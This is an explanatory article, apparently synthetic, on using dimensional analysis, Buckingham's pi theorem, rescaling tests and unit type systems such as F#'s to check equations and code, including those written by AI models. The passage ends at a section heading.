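# Dimensional and unit checking as a test of quantitative reasoning by AI models

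## Quantities, dimensions and units

Dimensional checking tests an equation, a calculation or a piece of program code by working out what kind of quantity each number in it measures. If one side of an equation comes out in metres and the other in seconds, the equation must be wrong, because a length cannot equal a time. A reader can see this without knowing the right equation. Physics students learn the method early to find slips in their own algebra, and it applies equally to equations and code that an AI model has written. It needs no answer key, so it is useful where models produce more calculations than people can work through by hand, but many wrong answers still pass.

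### A number times a unit

The value of a physical quantity, such as the speed of a car, is a number times a unit. The unit is a reference amount of the same quantity, and the number is the ratio of the quantity to that reference. *SP 330*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the International System of Units (SI), gives the example of a speed that can be written as 25 m/s or 90 km/h. The number and unit change, but the speed is the same. This is usually written as A = {A}[A], where {A} is the number and [A] is the unit.

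An equation can therefore relate either quantities or their numerical values. The equation l = vt, distance equals speed times time, relates quantities and holds in any units. The formula l = vt/3.6 relates numbers and holds only if l is in metres, v in kilometres per hour and t in seconds. NIST recommends the first form in its guide for authors because it is universal. Ordinary program code is closer to the second. A variable usually holds only the number {A}, and the unit is in a comment, the variable's name or the programmer's memory.

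SI units combine without conversion factors, so metrologists, the scientists of measurement, call them coherent. *Dimensionless Units in the SI* (Mohr and Phillips, 2014) gives the example of a 2 kg mass moving at 3 m/s. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 kg m²/s², or 9 joules, because a joule is 1 kg m²/s². Kilometres per hour are outside the coherent set, which is why the factor of 3.6 appeared above.

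### Dimensions as lists of exponents

A dimension is the kind of quantity a number measures, regardless of scale. Metres, feet and miles are different units of one dimension, length. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, formally defines a dimension as an expression of how a quantity depends on the base quantities, as a product of powers, "omitting any numerical factor". The SI has seven base quantities: time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. A dimension is therefore a list of seven exponents, of which mechanics mostly needs three.

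| Quantity | SI unit | Length | Mass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | metre per second | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Acceleration | metre per second squared | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Force | newton | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Energy | joule | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Torque (turning force) | newton metre | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Frequency | hertz | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Angle | radian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, dividing subtracts them, and taking a square root halves them. Force is (1, 1, −2) and distance is (1, 0, 0), so their product is (2, 1, −2), the dimension of energy. McKeever (2022) uses this arithmetic in a checker for a small programming language. The checker accepts any multiplication and returns the sum of the two lists of exponents. It accepts an addition only if the two lists are identical, and returns that list.

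The choice of seven base quantities and the decision to ignore whether a quantity has a direction are both conventions. The second is one reason torque and energy have the same exponents in the table.

A quantity whose exponents are all zero is dimensionless. Examples include ratios of two quantities of the same kind (the refractive index is one speed divided by another), counts and, in the SI, angles. Pi groups, which are products of a problem's variables in which every exponent cancels, are also dimensionless.

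### The rules of a dimensional check

The main rule is dimensional homogeneity, which requires terms that are added, subtracted, compared or equated to have the same dimension. UCF's *Units and Measurement*, a chapter of an introductory physics textbook, gives this rule and a second one, that the argument of a sine, logarithm or exponential must be dimensionless. A dimensional check tests whether an equation or program obeys both rules.

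The rule about functions is less obvious than the rule about sums, and Koks (2017), in *Can you take the logarithm of a dimensioned quantity?*, shows why it is needed. The natural logarithm of X is the area under the curve 1/x from 1 to X. For a distance of 2 km, that area is about 0.69 if the distance is measured in kilometres (X = 2) and about 7.6 if it is measured in metres (X = 2000), so "the logarithm of a distance" has no definite meaning. Dividing by a unit first solves the problem. For example, a pressure divided by one megapascal is an ordinary number, so its logarithm is well defined.

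Textbooks often give a different reason why the argument of an exponential or similar function must be dimensionless. The exponential is the series 1 + x + x²/2 + …, and if x were a length, the series would add a pure number to a length to an area. Mohr and Phillips use this argument to exclude the radian from the inside of an exponential. Matta, Massa and colleagues (2010), in *Can One Take the Logarithm or the Sine of a Dimensioned Quantity*, call it a fallacy. In the full Taylor series, each power of x multiplies a derivative with the inverse dimension, so all the terms have the same dimension. Matta and colleagues say the rule holds simply because these functions take pure numbers and return pure numbers. They seem to be right, though checking works the same way under either explanation.

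An equation that breaks homogeneity is not a law of physics, but it can still be numerically true. In time t, a stone dropped from rest reaches a speed v = gt and falls a distance s = ½gt², where g is the acceleration of gravity. Adding the two equations gives v + s = gt + ½gt². The two sides are numerically equal, but each adds a speed to a distance. Matta and colleagues call the combined equation devoid of physical meaning, and it fails a dimensional check.

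### The pendulum

A weight on a string of length L, swinging through a small angle, takes a time

T = 2π√(L/g)

to go back and forth once. Suppose a student or a model half remembers the formula and writes 2π√(g/L) instead.

The exponents of L are (1, 0, 0) and those of g are (1, 0, −2). In the correct formula, L/g has exponents (0, 0, 2), and the square root halves them to (0, 0, 1), which is a time. The 2π is a pure number, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The left side is also a time, so the formula passes. In the inverted version, g/L has exponents (0, 0, −2), and its square root has (0, 0, −1), which is "per second" rather than a time, so the formula fails.

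The slip is easy to make because the inverted root is also a property of the pendulum. As the derivation on physics.info shows, √(g/L) is the angular frequency in radians per second. A dimensional check exposes the mistake at every length, while trying out numbers usually does but can miss it. With g at 9.8 m/s², a pendulum 1 m long has a period of 2.0 s, and the inverted formula gives 19.7. For a pendulum 9.8 m long, both formulas give 6.3.

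If the model gets the square root right but omits the 2π, it gives a 1 m pendulum a period of 0.32 s, which is too short by a factor of about six. The formula still passes the dimensional check because both sides are times. It also passes whatever the size of the swing, although it is accurate only for small swings. Matta and colleagues describe homogeneity as necessary but not sufficient for an equation to be correct.

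### Dimension, scale and kind

A number can have the wrong dimension, be on the wrong scale, or measure the wrong kind of thing. It helps to distinguish these errors because detecting each one requires different information.

A dimension check tests whether an answer is the right kind of quantity. For example, a runner covers 10 metres in 5 seconds, and a solver calculating the runner's speed multiplies distance by time instead of dividing. The exponents alone show that the answer, 50 metre-seconds, is not a speed, because the exponent of time is 1 and should be −1.

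A scale error occurs when a result has the right dimension but its number is wrong by a conversion factor or a power of ten. For example, a 2 kg mass moving at 3 m/s, or 10.8 km/h, has a kinetic energy of 9 J. If a program puts 10.8 into ½mv² and reports the result in joules, it returns about 117. The result is too large by a factor of 3.6² because the formula squares the speed. A dimensional check does not catch this error, since km/h and m/s are both units of speed. A unit check also requires the scales to match, so metres and feet cannot be mixed without conversion.

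A unit check therefore needs a table of conversion factors as well as the exponents. BIPM, the international bureau that maintains the SI, announced a more inclusive official list of non-SI units, each with its coefficient, in *Updated SI Brochure clarifies the status of non-SI units* (2026). One coefficient is enough for most units, but temperature readings can also need an offset. A difference of 1 °C equals a difference of 1 K, but a reading in degrees Celsius is 273.15 lower than the same reading in kelvins, so a checker has to distinguish readings from differences.

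A quantity can have the right dimensions and still be the wrong kind of quantity. Torque and energy have the same dimensional exponents, and both come out as kg m²/s² in base units, but adding them is meaningless. ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the same international vocabulary, defines a kind of quantity as what mutually comparable quantities have in common, and describes the division into kinds as "to some extent arbitrary". Heat and kinetic energy count as the same kind, but heat capacity and entropy count as different kinds even though they share the unit joule per kelvin.

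Confusing kinds of quantity can change the number as well as the meaning. Frequency in hertz and angular frequency in radians per second both reduce to "per second", but they differ by a factor of 2π. Mohr and Phillips imagine a turntable whose owner reports a rotation frequency of "1". The turntable could be turning one revolution a second or one radian a second (0.16 Hz). The same confusion can arise with counts. Air contains about 5 × 10²⁴ oxygen molecules per cubic metre and twice as many oxygen atoms, and the SI unit for both figures is "per cubic metre".

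In radiation medicine, the gray measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. The sievert measures the same energy, weighted by how much biological harm that type of radiation does. Both are joules per kilogram, but according to NIST they have separate names because mixing them up could endanger people's health.

Special names help human readers more than they help a checker that reduces everything to exponents. Flater, in *Redressing grievances with the treatment of dimensionless quantities in SI*, traces the difficulty to the design of the system, because dimensional analysis cannot tell one dimensionless quantity from another if a fixed set of dimensions describes every quantity. A checker can carry a name such as "torque" alongside the exponents, as McKeever proposes, and reject the addition of torque to work. But while exponents add when quantities are multiplied,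 no similar rule gives the name of the product. Force times distance may be torque or work, depending on their directions, and in McKeever's scheme the product of two named quantities has no name until the programmer supplies one.

### What a check costs and what it presupposes

A dimensional check takes very little computation, since each multiplication means adding seven pairs of small numbers and each plus or equals sign means comparing seven pairs. It can also be done before a program runs, as in unit type systems, which attach units to numbers and reject inconsistent programs. More important for testing AI models, the check needs no reference answer. Somebody must solve a pendulum problem before a model's answer can be marked in the ordinary way, but checking the answer's dimensions requires knowing only that L is a length, g an acceleration and T a time.

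A unit or dimension check depends on annotations, which are statements, in code or in comments, of a variable's unit or dimension. The check compares a calculation with these annotations but doesn't test whether they are true. If a programmer labels 90 as metres per second when the sensor reports kilometres per hour, every later line can be consistent and every result wrong. If the programmer labels g, an acceleration, as a speed, the correct pendulum formula fails the check. Much existing code has no annotations at all.

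### Verifiers, recall and reward

In work on AI models, a verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a model's output, or scores it. A dimensional check is one kind of verifier. Other kinds include running a program against test cases and comparing a final answer with the textbook's answer.

Recall is the share of errors that a check flags, and a false alarm is a flag on a correct solution. Suppose a model solves 200 problems and gets 50 wrong. If the check flags 20 of the wrong solutions and 3 of the right ones, its recall is 40%, and it has raised three false alarms. Recall depends on the kind of error as much as on the check. A dimensional check has a recall of 100% on a batch of pendulum period formulas with length and gravity swapped, but zero on a batch missing only the 2π, because 2π is dimensionless.

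A unit check can raise a false alarm on correct code. For example, the formula l = vt/3.6 correctly gives 50 metres for a speed of 90 km/h and a time of 2 seconds. But if the code doesn't record that 3.6 is a conversion factor, a check that treats it as a bare number finds metres on one side and kilometre-seconds per hour on the other, and flags the line.

Verifiers are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a procedure gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a dimensional check alone determines the reward, a pendulum formula missing its factor of 2π gets the same reward as the correct one.

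## Checking an equation, and what Buckingham's theorem adds

The pendulum check in the previous section took a few lines of arithmetic by hand. A program can do the same check on a formula of any length if it is given the dimensions of each symbol. Buckingham's theorem gives the general form that any correct formula must have, and it requires only a list of the variables in the problem and their dimensions.

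### Checking a formula as a tree

A formula is structured as a tree. The symbols and numbers are leaves, and each operation is a node that joins the parts it acts on. For example, v² = u² + 2as gives the speed v of a car that starts at speed u and accelerates at a rate a over a distance s. The equals sign is at the top of the tree, with v² below it on the left and a plus sign below it on the right. The plus sign joins u² and 2as.

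The check has four steps:

1. Parse the formula into a tree.
2. Give each symbol its list of exponents, and give each plain number a list of zeros.
3. Work upwards, computing the exponents of each node from those of the nodes below it.
4. Stop at the first node whose parts should match and don't, and report it.

The rules for step 3 depend on the operation.

| Operation | Requirement | Exponents of the result |
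|---|---|---|
| A × B | none | A's plus B's |
| A / B | none | A's minus B's |
| A to a fixed power q | none | q times A's |
| A + B, A − B | A and B match | the same as A's |
| A = B, A < B | A and B match | none (the result is true or false) |
| sin A, exp A, log A | A is dimensionless | all zero |
| derivative of A with respect to x | none | A's minus x's |
| integral of A over x | none | A's plus x's |

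Suppose a model writes v² = u² + 2at, with the time t in place of the distance s. If we list the exponents of length, mass and time in that order, u has (1, 0, −1), so u² has (2, 0, −2). The acceleration a has (1, 0, −2) and t has (0, 0, 1), so 2at has (1, 0, −1). The equation fails the check because it adds u² and 2at, which have different dimensions.

In v² = u² + 2at, the plus sign is correct and the error is in one of the terms it joins, but the check doesn't show which. Changing t back to s repairs the formula. Deleting the squares gives v = u + 2at, which also passes the check but is wrong, because the correct formula is v = u + at.

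Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs*, built a checker of this type for a language in which engineers write the equations of physical simulations. The checker visits child nodes before parents and raises an error at any sum whose terms have different dimensions. They consider this error severe because it usually comes from wrong units or a mistake in the physical model.

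### Roots, derivatives and unknown constants

The square root of a length has a length exponent of ½. Some designers of unit systems have disliked such fractional exponents because nobody can picture half a dimension. Bridgman (1922), in *Dimensional Analysis*, replied that a time to the power of minus two is just as hard to picture, and physicists use that constantly. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, gives an example of a real quantity with a fractional exponent: the amplitude of a wavefunction in one dimension has a length exponent of −½. Allen's checker therefore stores exponents as fractions and accepts any fixed fractional power.

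*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) describes a stricter equation search, which allows non-integer powers only of dimensionless terms. This rule is reasonable for that search because it first converts all its data to dimensionless form. The same rule would reject a correct textbook formula such as the pendulum period, 2π√(L/g).

If the exponent n is a variable, the dimension of xⁿ depends on a value that may not be available until the program runs, so x has to be dimensionless.

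When checking dimensions, derivatives work like division and integrals like multiplication. Speed is the derivative of distance with respect to time, so its exponents are those of distance minus those of time. Integrating a force over a distance gives an energy. In Habera and Zilian's checker, a gradient (a derivative with respect to position) lowers the exponent of length by one, and an integral over a three-dimensional region raises it by three. The language they worked in has no time derivatives, so the user has to add the time scale by hand.

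A constant of unknown dimension is harder to handle, though the checker can sometimes work out the dimension. For example, the Helmholtz equation is −Δu + κ²u = f, where Δu is u differentiated twice with respect to position. Habera and Zilian point out that Δu and κ²u have the same dimension only if κ has the dimension of one over length.

But an unknown constant can also hide a mistake. If the model writes v² = u² + Kat and doesn't state what K is, a checker that solves for K will assign it the dimensions of speed and pass the formula. If K appears in several places, the dimensions found for it must agree, but a constant that appears only once can nearly always be given dimensions that fit.

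Bridgman showed that any equation that fits a set of measurements can be made to pass a dimensional check by adding constants with the right dimensions. Someone who measures the tide in feet and hours might find that its height follows h = 5 sin(0.5066t). As written, this takes the sine of a time and equates a length to a number. But the observer can multiply h by a constant C₁ with dimension one over length, and t by a constant C₂ with dimension one over time, both equal to 1 in feet and hours. The formula then passes and holds in any units. A checker that lets every number have whatever dimension makes the equation pass will therefore accept almost anything. It can instead treat undeclared numbers as dimensionless, but this causes false alarms like the one over the factor of 3.6 in the previous section.

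### Buckingham's theorem

Physicists reasoned from dimensions long before they had a general theorem. Joseph Fourier wrote about homogeneity in 1822, and MIT OpenCourseWare traces the "method of dimensions" to Lord Rayleigh's *The Theory of Sound* (1877). Vaschy published a version of the theorem in 1892 and Riabouchinsky another in 1911. The theorem is named after Edgar Buckingham, who worked at the US National Bureau of Standards from 1905 to 1937 (Hanche-Olsen, 2004) and published *On Physically Similar Systems* in 1914.

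The theorem concerns n positive quantities q₁, …, qₙ and an equation F(q₁, …, qₙ) = 0 that relates them. The equation must stay true when the base units change size, for example from metres to feet. Write the exponents of the quantities as a matrix, with a row for each base dimension and a column for each quantity, and let k be the rank of this matrix. The equation is then equivalent to one of the form

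G(Π₁, …, Πₙ₋ₖ) = 0,

where Π₁, …, Πₙ₋ₖ are independent pi groups, the dimensionless products introduced earlier. Independent means that no group is a product of powers of the others.

The rank is the size of the largest subset of the quantities that has no dimensionless product. It usually equals the number of base dimensions in the problem, and many textbooks state the theorem that way, but the two can differ. For example, a problem with two speeds, v and c, involves two base dimensions, length and time. Subtracting two dimensions from two quantities would leave no pi groups, but v/c is dimensionless. The two columns of the matrix are identical, so the rank is 1 and the theorem correctly gives 2 − 1 = 1 pi group.

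### Why the theorem holds

Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the number for every length by 100 and for every area by 100², and divides the number for every density by 100³. In general, a change of units multiplies the number for a quantity by the factor for each base unit, raised to the exponent that base unit has in the quantity.

Miyamoto (2026) derives the theorem in *A linear-algebraic formulation of dimensional analysis with constraints* by taking logarithms, which turn these multiplications into additions. Let A be the matrix of exponents, y the list of logarithms of the n quantities, and λ the list of logarithms of the factors for the base units. A change of units then replaces y with y + Aᵀλ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

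Take a product of powers of the quantities, and let e be the list of exponents. The change of units adds e · Aᵀλ = (Ae) · λ to the logarithm of the product. The product is dimensionless if this is zero for every λ, which requires Ae = 0. The lists e that satisfy this equation form the null space of A, so finding the pi groups means solving a set of linear equations. By a standard result of linear algebra, the null space has n − k independent members.

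We still have to show that a law can depend only on the pi groups. Suppose two sets of measurements give the same value for every group. The difference between their logarithms is then orthogonal to the null space of A, so it has the form Aᵀλ. This means the two sets could describe the same quantities in two systems of units. A law that doesn't depend on the choice of units must therefore hold for both sets or for neither.

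The argument takes logarithms, so it needs positive quantities, and Miyamoto notes that a quantity that can pass through zero needs separate treatment. The theorem is otherwise firmly established. Allen's work includes a proof checked in Lean, a proof assistant, and Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, had already formalized dimensional analysis in the same system.

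### Drag on a sphere

A fluid flowing past a sphere pushes on it with a drag force F. Suppose F depends on the fluid's density ρ, speed v and viscosity μ (how strongly it resists flowing), and on the sphere's diameter D. The exponents of mass, length and time in each quantity's dimensions are as follows.

| | F | ρ | v | D | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
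| Time | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rank is at most 3, since there are three rows. It is exactly 3 because no product of powers of ρ, v and D is dimensionless, unless all the powers are zero. Of these, only ρ contains mass and only v contains time, so a dimensionless product can't include either, and D alone is a length. With five quantities, there are 5 − 3 = 2 pi groups.

To find them, write a general product as FᵃρᵇvᶜDᵈμᵉ and require each exponent to cancel:

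- length: a − 3b + c + d − e = 0
- mass: a + b + e = 0
- time: −2a − c − e = 0

Three equations in five unknowns leave two free choices. Setting a = 1 and e = 0 gives b = −1, c = −2 and d = −2. Setting a = 0 and e = −1 gives b = c = d = 1. The groups are

Π₁ = F/(ρv²D²) and Π₂ = ρvD/μ.

Π₂ is the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity, and Π₁ is proportional to the drag coefficient. Habera and Zilian get the same pair from the full seven-row SI matrix, in which the other four rows are all zeros.

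Any correct formula for the drag must therefore have the form

F = ρv²D² φ(ρvD/μ),

where φ is some function of one variable. This excludes many plausible slips. F = ρv²D is short of one length, and F = ρvD² has the wrong power of time. F = ρv²D² + μv fails at the plus sign, because μv isn't a force.

A great deal survives, though. If φ is a constant, drag grows with the square of the speed, which is roughly right for a ball moving fast through air. If φ is 3π divided by the Reynolds number, the formula becomes F = 3πμvD, which is Stokes's law for very slow flow. Among formulas that are a single product of powers, the survivors are

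F = C ρ¹⁻ˢ v²⁻ˢ D²⁻ˢ μˢ

for any number s. Setting s = 2 gives F = Cμ²/ρ, a drag that depends on neither the speed nor the size of the sphere, and that would push on a sphere in still water. It passes every dimensional check. Sums of these products pass too, as does any other function of the Reynolds number.

Reducing a function of four variables to a function of one still saves a lot of work. An experimenter who wanted ten values of each variable would need 10,000 measurements without the theorem and ten with it. *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (2023) notes more generally that the work such analyses require typically grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

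The result can also test a model's answers even when φ is unknown. In the same fluid, doubling the diameter and halving the speed leaves both the Reynolds number and ρv²D² unchanged, so the drag must stay the same. If the five variables are the right ones, a model that gives different forces for a 10 cm sphere at 1 m/s and a 20 cm sphere at 0.5 m/s has made at least one mistake.

### What the theorem can verify

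The theorem can show that a variable is missing. In *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions*, Tarrus and Gisbert (2026) write the dimensional exponents of the inputs as a matrix A and those of the output as a list b, then look for powers β with Aβ = b. If no solution exists, no product of powers of the inputs has the dimension of the output, so at least one input must be missing.

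Bridgman gives the example of two stars that orbit each other. The time of an orbit can't depend only on the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between the stars, because no combination of masses and a distance has the dimension of time. The missing quantity is the gravitational constant G, which is easy to forget because nobody can vary it. With G included, the orbital time is √(r³/Gm₁) times an unknown function of m₂/m₁.

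Dimensional analysis can also reveal a superfluous variable. If someone lists a pendulum's period, length, mass and gravitational acceleration, only the mass has a dimension that includes mass. No other variable can cancel that dimension, so the period can't depend on the mass.

Both tests are easy to get around. If the list of variables for the pendulum also includes the density of the air, the bob's mass can reappear in the group m/(ρL³). And if a model omits viscosity when deriving the drag on a sphere, four variables remain with rank 3, and the theorem gives F = Cρv²D². This equation is dimensionally consistent but badly wrong for a ball bearing sinking through honey. Omitting density instead gives F = CμvD, which works for the ball bearing in honey but not for a cricket ball in flight.

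Another problem arises when one variable is defined in terms of others. Miyamoto adds the kinematic viscosity ν = μ/ρ to the list of variables for drag. This raises the number of groups to three, but two of them, ρvD/μ and vD/ν, are the same number. The exponents alone don't reveal this, so the definition has to be included as an extra equation.

A verifier that marks a model's pi groups must also accept more than one right answer. In the sphere problem, Fρ/μ² is as valid as F/(ρv²D²), because it equals Π₁Π₂², but a verifier that compared answers with a list of named textbook groups would mark it wrong. The verifier should instead check that each proposed group is dimensionless, that the groups are independent, and that there are n − k of them.

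The theorem doesn't determine the function of the groups, or any numerical constant. Miyamoto illustrates this with a body of mass m that falls from rest through a fluid whose drag is k times its speed. The groups are vk/(mg) and kt/m, and solving Newton's equation gives

vk/(mg) = 1 − exp(−kt/m).

Suppose a model instead answers that vk/(mg) = x/(1 + x), where x = kt/m. This has the right groups and behaves correctly at both extremes, since the speed starts out as gt and levels off at mg/k. But when x = 1 it gives 50% of the final speed, and the true figure is 63%. Only working through the physics, or measuring the speed, can show that the formula is wrong.

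### The rescaling test

The check so far requires a readable formula, which many programs and all trained neural networks lack. A tester can still find out whether their answers depend on the choice of units. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) describes this test for a model that predicts a force. The tester converts the inputs from SI to CGS units (centimetres, grams and seconds), runs the model on the new numbers, and converts the predicted force back to newtons. The result should match the prediction from the original inputs.

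Consider a sphere 0.1 m across in water, with a density of 1000 kg/m³, flowing at 1 m/s. In CGS these become 10 cm, 1 g/cm³ and 100 cm/s, and a newton is 100,000 CGS units of force. Three hidden formulas would give these results:

| Hidden formula | SI run (N) | CGS run, converted back (N) |
|---|---|---|
| ρv²D² | 10 | 10 |
| ρv²D | 100 | 1 |
| ρv³D | 100 | 100 |

The test exposes ρv²D, whose answers differ by a factor of 100 because it is short of one length. ρv³D isn't a force either, but it passes because its error is an extra "per second" and both systems of units use the second. Measuring time in minutes in one of them would expose the error. The full condition in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* covers every choice of factors for mass, length and time, so a practical test should change all three by unrelated amounts.

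One way to do that is to pick the factors at random. *numericalunits 1.13*, a Python package by Byrnes from 2013, gives the metre, kilogram, second, coulomb and kelvin random values. The user multiplies each input by its unit, divides the result by the desired unit, and runs the calculation twice, with new random values each time. If the calculation is consistent, the random values cancel and the answers agree. An inconsistent calculation, such as converting 1 cm to atmospheres, gives a different answer each time.

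This works with almost any numerical code, including old routines whose code nobody can inspect, because each quantity is still an ordinary number. It doesn't show where a mistake is, and it can miss one whose effect is tiny, such as a spurious term that changes only the fiftieth decimal place. False alarms occur when a routine stops at a fixed tolerance, say 0.000001, since that number means something different in each run. Byrnes considers such alarms useful, because a result that depends on the tolerance deserves attention anyway.

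The developers of MOM6, an ocean model, use a more precise version. MOM6's *Dimensional Consistency Testing* describes how the program multiplies its internal quantities by powers of two. Computers store a number as a fraction times a power of two, so this changes only the stored exponent and causes no rounding. Multiplying lengths by 2⁶ and times by 2⁴ multiplies speeds by 2², and a consistent program must still return identical results down to the last bit. Developers can compare detailed logs from two runs to find the first line that differs and trace the fault from there.

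MOM6 also scales horizontal and vertical distances separately, so this test catches a program that adds one to the other. An ordinary dimensional check would miss the error, because both are lengths in the SI. The same approach could separate other kinds of quantity that share a dimension, as long as a correct calculation never needs to convert one to the other.

A rescaling test and a tree check usually agree, but not always. A program that computes a pendulum's period on Earth as 2.007√L, with L in metres, is correct but fails the rescaling test, because the 2.007 includes the value of g and doesn't change with the units. Bridgman discusses the equation v + s = gt + ½gt² for a falling stone, which fails the tree check, as the previous section explained. It still stays true in any units, because v = gt and s = ½gt² each hold separately. An equation that stays true when the units change is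 guaranteed to be homogeneous only if its variables have no other relation to each other.

A trained model's predictions are approximate in any units, so we can't expect exact agreement. *On Buckingham's Π-Theorem* (2019) proves a version of the theorem for this case. If a function obeys the scaling law with a small error, then over a limited range of inputs it is close to one of the forms the theorem allows.

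### Choosing the variables

The main objection to dimensional analysis is that whoever lists the variables must already know most of the physics. Bridgman presents this objection through an imaginary critic. Rayleigh had shown that a small drop of liquid oscillates with a period proportional to √(ρr³/σ), where ρ is the liquid's density, r the drop's radius and σ its surface tension. The critic asks how anyone knew to leave out viscosity. Bridgman concedes that only experience, or the full equations of fluid motion, can settle that. The formula applies only to drops for which viscosity has little effect.

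The choice of base dimensions can build in physical assumptions. In 1915 Rayleigh studied the heat that a warm body loses to a stream of liquid, treating heat, temperature, length and time as independent dimensions. His six quantities had rank 4, which gave two groups and so an unknown function of one variable. Riabouchinsky objected that temperature is the average energy of molecules, so heat and temperature share a dimension. The rank then falls to 3 and the unknown function has two variables, so knowing more about heat seemed to give a weaker result.

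Rayleigh replied that the usual equations of heat conduction contain information about heat that Riabouchinsky's version ignored. Bridgman found this unsatisfying as a general rule, since it doesn't tell someone without Rayleigh's intuition which dimensions to choose. Still, Rayleigh seems to have been right about this problem. Keeping heat and temperature separate amounts to assuming that the energy of individual molecules doesn't affect how the body cools, which is true for an ordinary liquid.

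The objection is serious for anyone who wants to discover a law from dimensions alone. It matters much less when checking a finished equation, which already contains its variables, and a textbook problem normally supplies most of the variables needed. It matters again when a model must also choose the variables. A model that leaves viscosity out of the honey problem will derive F = Cρv²D², and a verifier that uses the model's list of variables will accept that equation.

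## Units as types in programming languages

The tree check in the previous section works on one formula at a time, but a program may contain thousands of formulas, and the result of one often goes into another in a different file. A unit type system extends the check to the whole program by making units part of each value's type.

A type is a label for a kind of value, such as whole number, text, or true-or-false. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a machine, works out the type of every expression before the program runs. If the code tries to divide text by a number, the compiler stops and reports the line. This check needs no test data, and it covers rarely run code as thoroughly as the rest of the program.

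In F#, a language from Microsoft, a plain decimal number has the type `float` and a length in metres has the type `float<m>`. *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the F# specification, gives the example of a function that adds an x in square metres to a y in seconds. Addition requires both to have the same unit, so the compiler derives the equation m² = s, can't solve it, and rejects the program.

### The typing rules

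The units in F# build on the work of computer scientist Andrew Kennedy. Most of the rules below come from a small language he used for his proofs in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997), and the rule for square roots comes from F#. In the rules, u and v stand for any units.

| Expression | Requirement | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | any unit |
| any other plain number | none | no unit |
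| x + y, x − y | x and y have the same unit | that unit |
| x × y | none (x in u, y in v) | uv |
| x / y | none (x in u, y in v) | u/v |
| x to a fixed whole power n | none (x in u) | uⁿ |
| √x | the unit of x is a square, u² | u |
| x < y | x and y have the same unit | none (the result is true or false) |

The table resembles the earlier one for dimensions, but metres and feet are now separate symbols, so adding one to the other is an error. A programmer who wants to add them must first multiply the feet by the constant 0.3048 metres per foot. The compiler then cancels the feet and accepts the sum, but it doesn't check the constant's value, so it would also accept 3.048 metres per foot.

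Zero can have any unit because zero metres and zero feet are the same length. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, explain why the same rule can't apply to other numbers. Suppose a programmer writes ½at + v₀t for the distance an accelerating object travels, when the first term should be ½at². If the checker could infer a unit for the ½, it would infer seconds and accept the formula.

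When you multiply units, order and grouping don't matter, "no unit" behaves like the number 1, and every unit has an inverse. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties an abelian group. The group of units is also free, which means that a product of powers of base units, such as metres, kilograms and seconds, equals "no unit" only if every exponent is zero. Each unit therefore has exactly one list of whole-number exponents, and two units are equal if their lists match.

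Ordinary type checkers compare types symbol by symbol, so they would treat a newton metre and a metre newton as different types. In *Typing units correctly*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, Kennedy (2001) gave this as the reason programmers can't get proper unit checking by encoding units in an existing type system. The F# compiler first rewrites every unit in a standard form. According to Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*, it turns both `kg m s^-2` and `m /s s * kg` into `kg m/s^2`.

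### Solving for unknown units

Programmers can leave out some units. The compiler represents each missing unit with a variable, collects an equation from each sum, comparison and function call, and solves the equations.

Suppose the compiler has to find a unit u such that u² = m²/s². If u has exponent a for metres and b for seconds, then 2a = 2 and 2b = −2, so u = m/s. If the equation is u² = m instead, then 2a = 1, which no whole number satisfies, and the compiler reports an error. A system that allowed fractional exponents would give a = ½.

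Equations with several unknowns take more work. Kennedy, in *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#*, a set of slides from 2008, solves u³v² = kg⁶ as follows:

1. The unknown with the smallest exponent is v. Replace v with v kg³/u, which turns the equation into uv² = 1.
2. The unknown with the smallest exponent is now u. Replace u with u/v², which leaves u = 1.
3. Undo the replacements. The solution is u = 1/w² and v = w³kg³, where w can be any unit.

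Choosing "no unit" for w gives v = kg³, and choosing 1/kg gives u = kg² and a v with no unit. Every other solution comes from some choice of w. The method resembles Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, since each step uses the smallest exponent to shrink the others. It fails if only one unknown is left and its exponent doesn't divide the other exponents, as in u² = m. Kennedy had already shown in *Dimension Types* that any expression with a valid type has a most general type, which an algorithm can find without help from the programmer.

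Requiring whole-number exponents in units sometimes makes a checker reject correct code. The pendulum formula contains √(L/g), and L/g is in square seconds, so F# accepts it. If the programmer writes the equivalent expression √L/√g instead, F# rejects it, because L is in metres and the metre isn't the square of another unit. Kennedy argued in 1997 that a unit such as kg^½ would be a reason to revise the base units, but real formulas contain fractional powers of units. Danish and colleagues give the example of the Gauckler–Manning coefficient, which hydraulic engineers use for flow in open channels.

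### Functions that work in any unit

A function that squares its input works on metres, seconds and kilograms. If a language required a specific unit for every input, a programmer would need a separate copy of the function for each unit. F# avoids this by inferring that the function takes a number in any unit u and returns one in u². For a function that adds the squares of x and y, F# infers that both inputs must have the same unit.

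Kennedy gives a longer example, which estimates the slope of a function f at the point x from two nearby values:

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

If x has unit u and f(x) has unit v, the compiler can infer that h must have unit u and that the result has unit v/u. For example, if f gives a position in metres at a time in seconds, the result is a speed in metres per second. The programmer writes no units in the function.

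### Kennedy's invariance result

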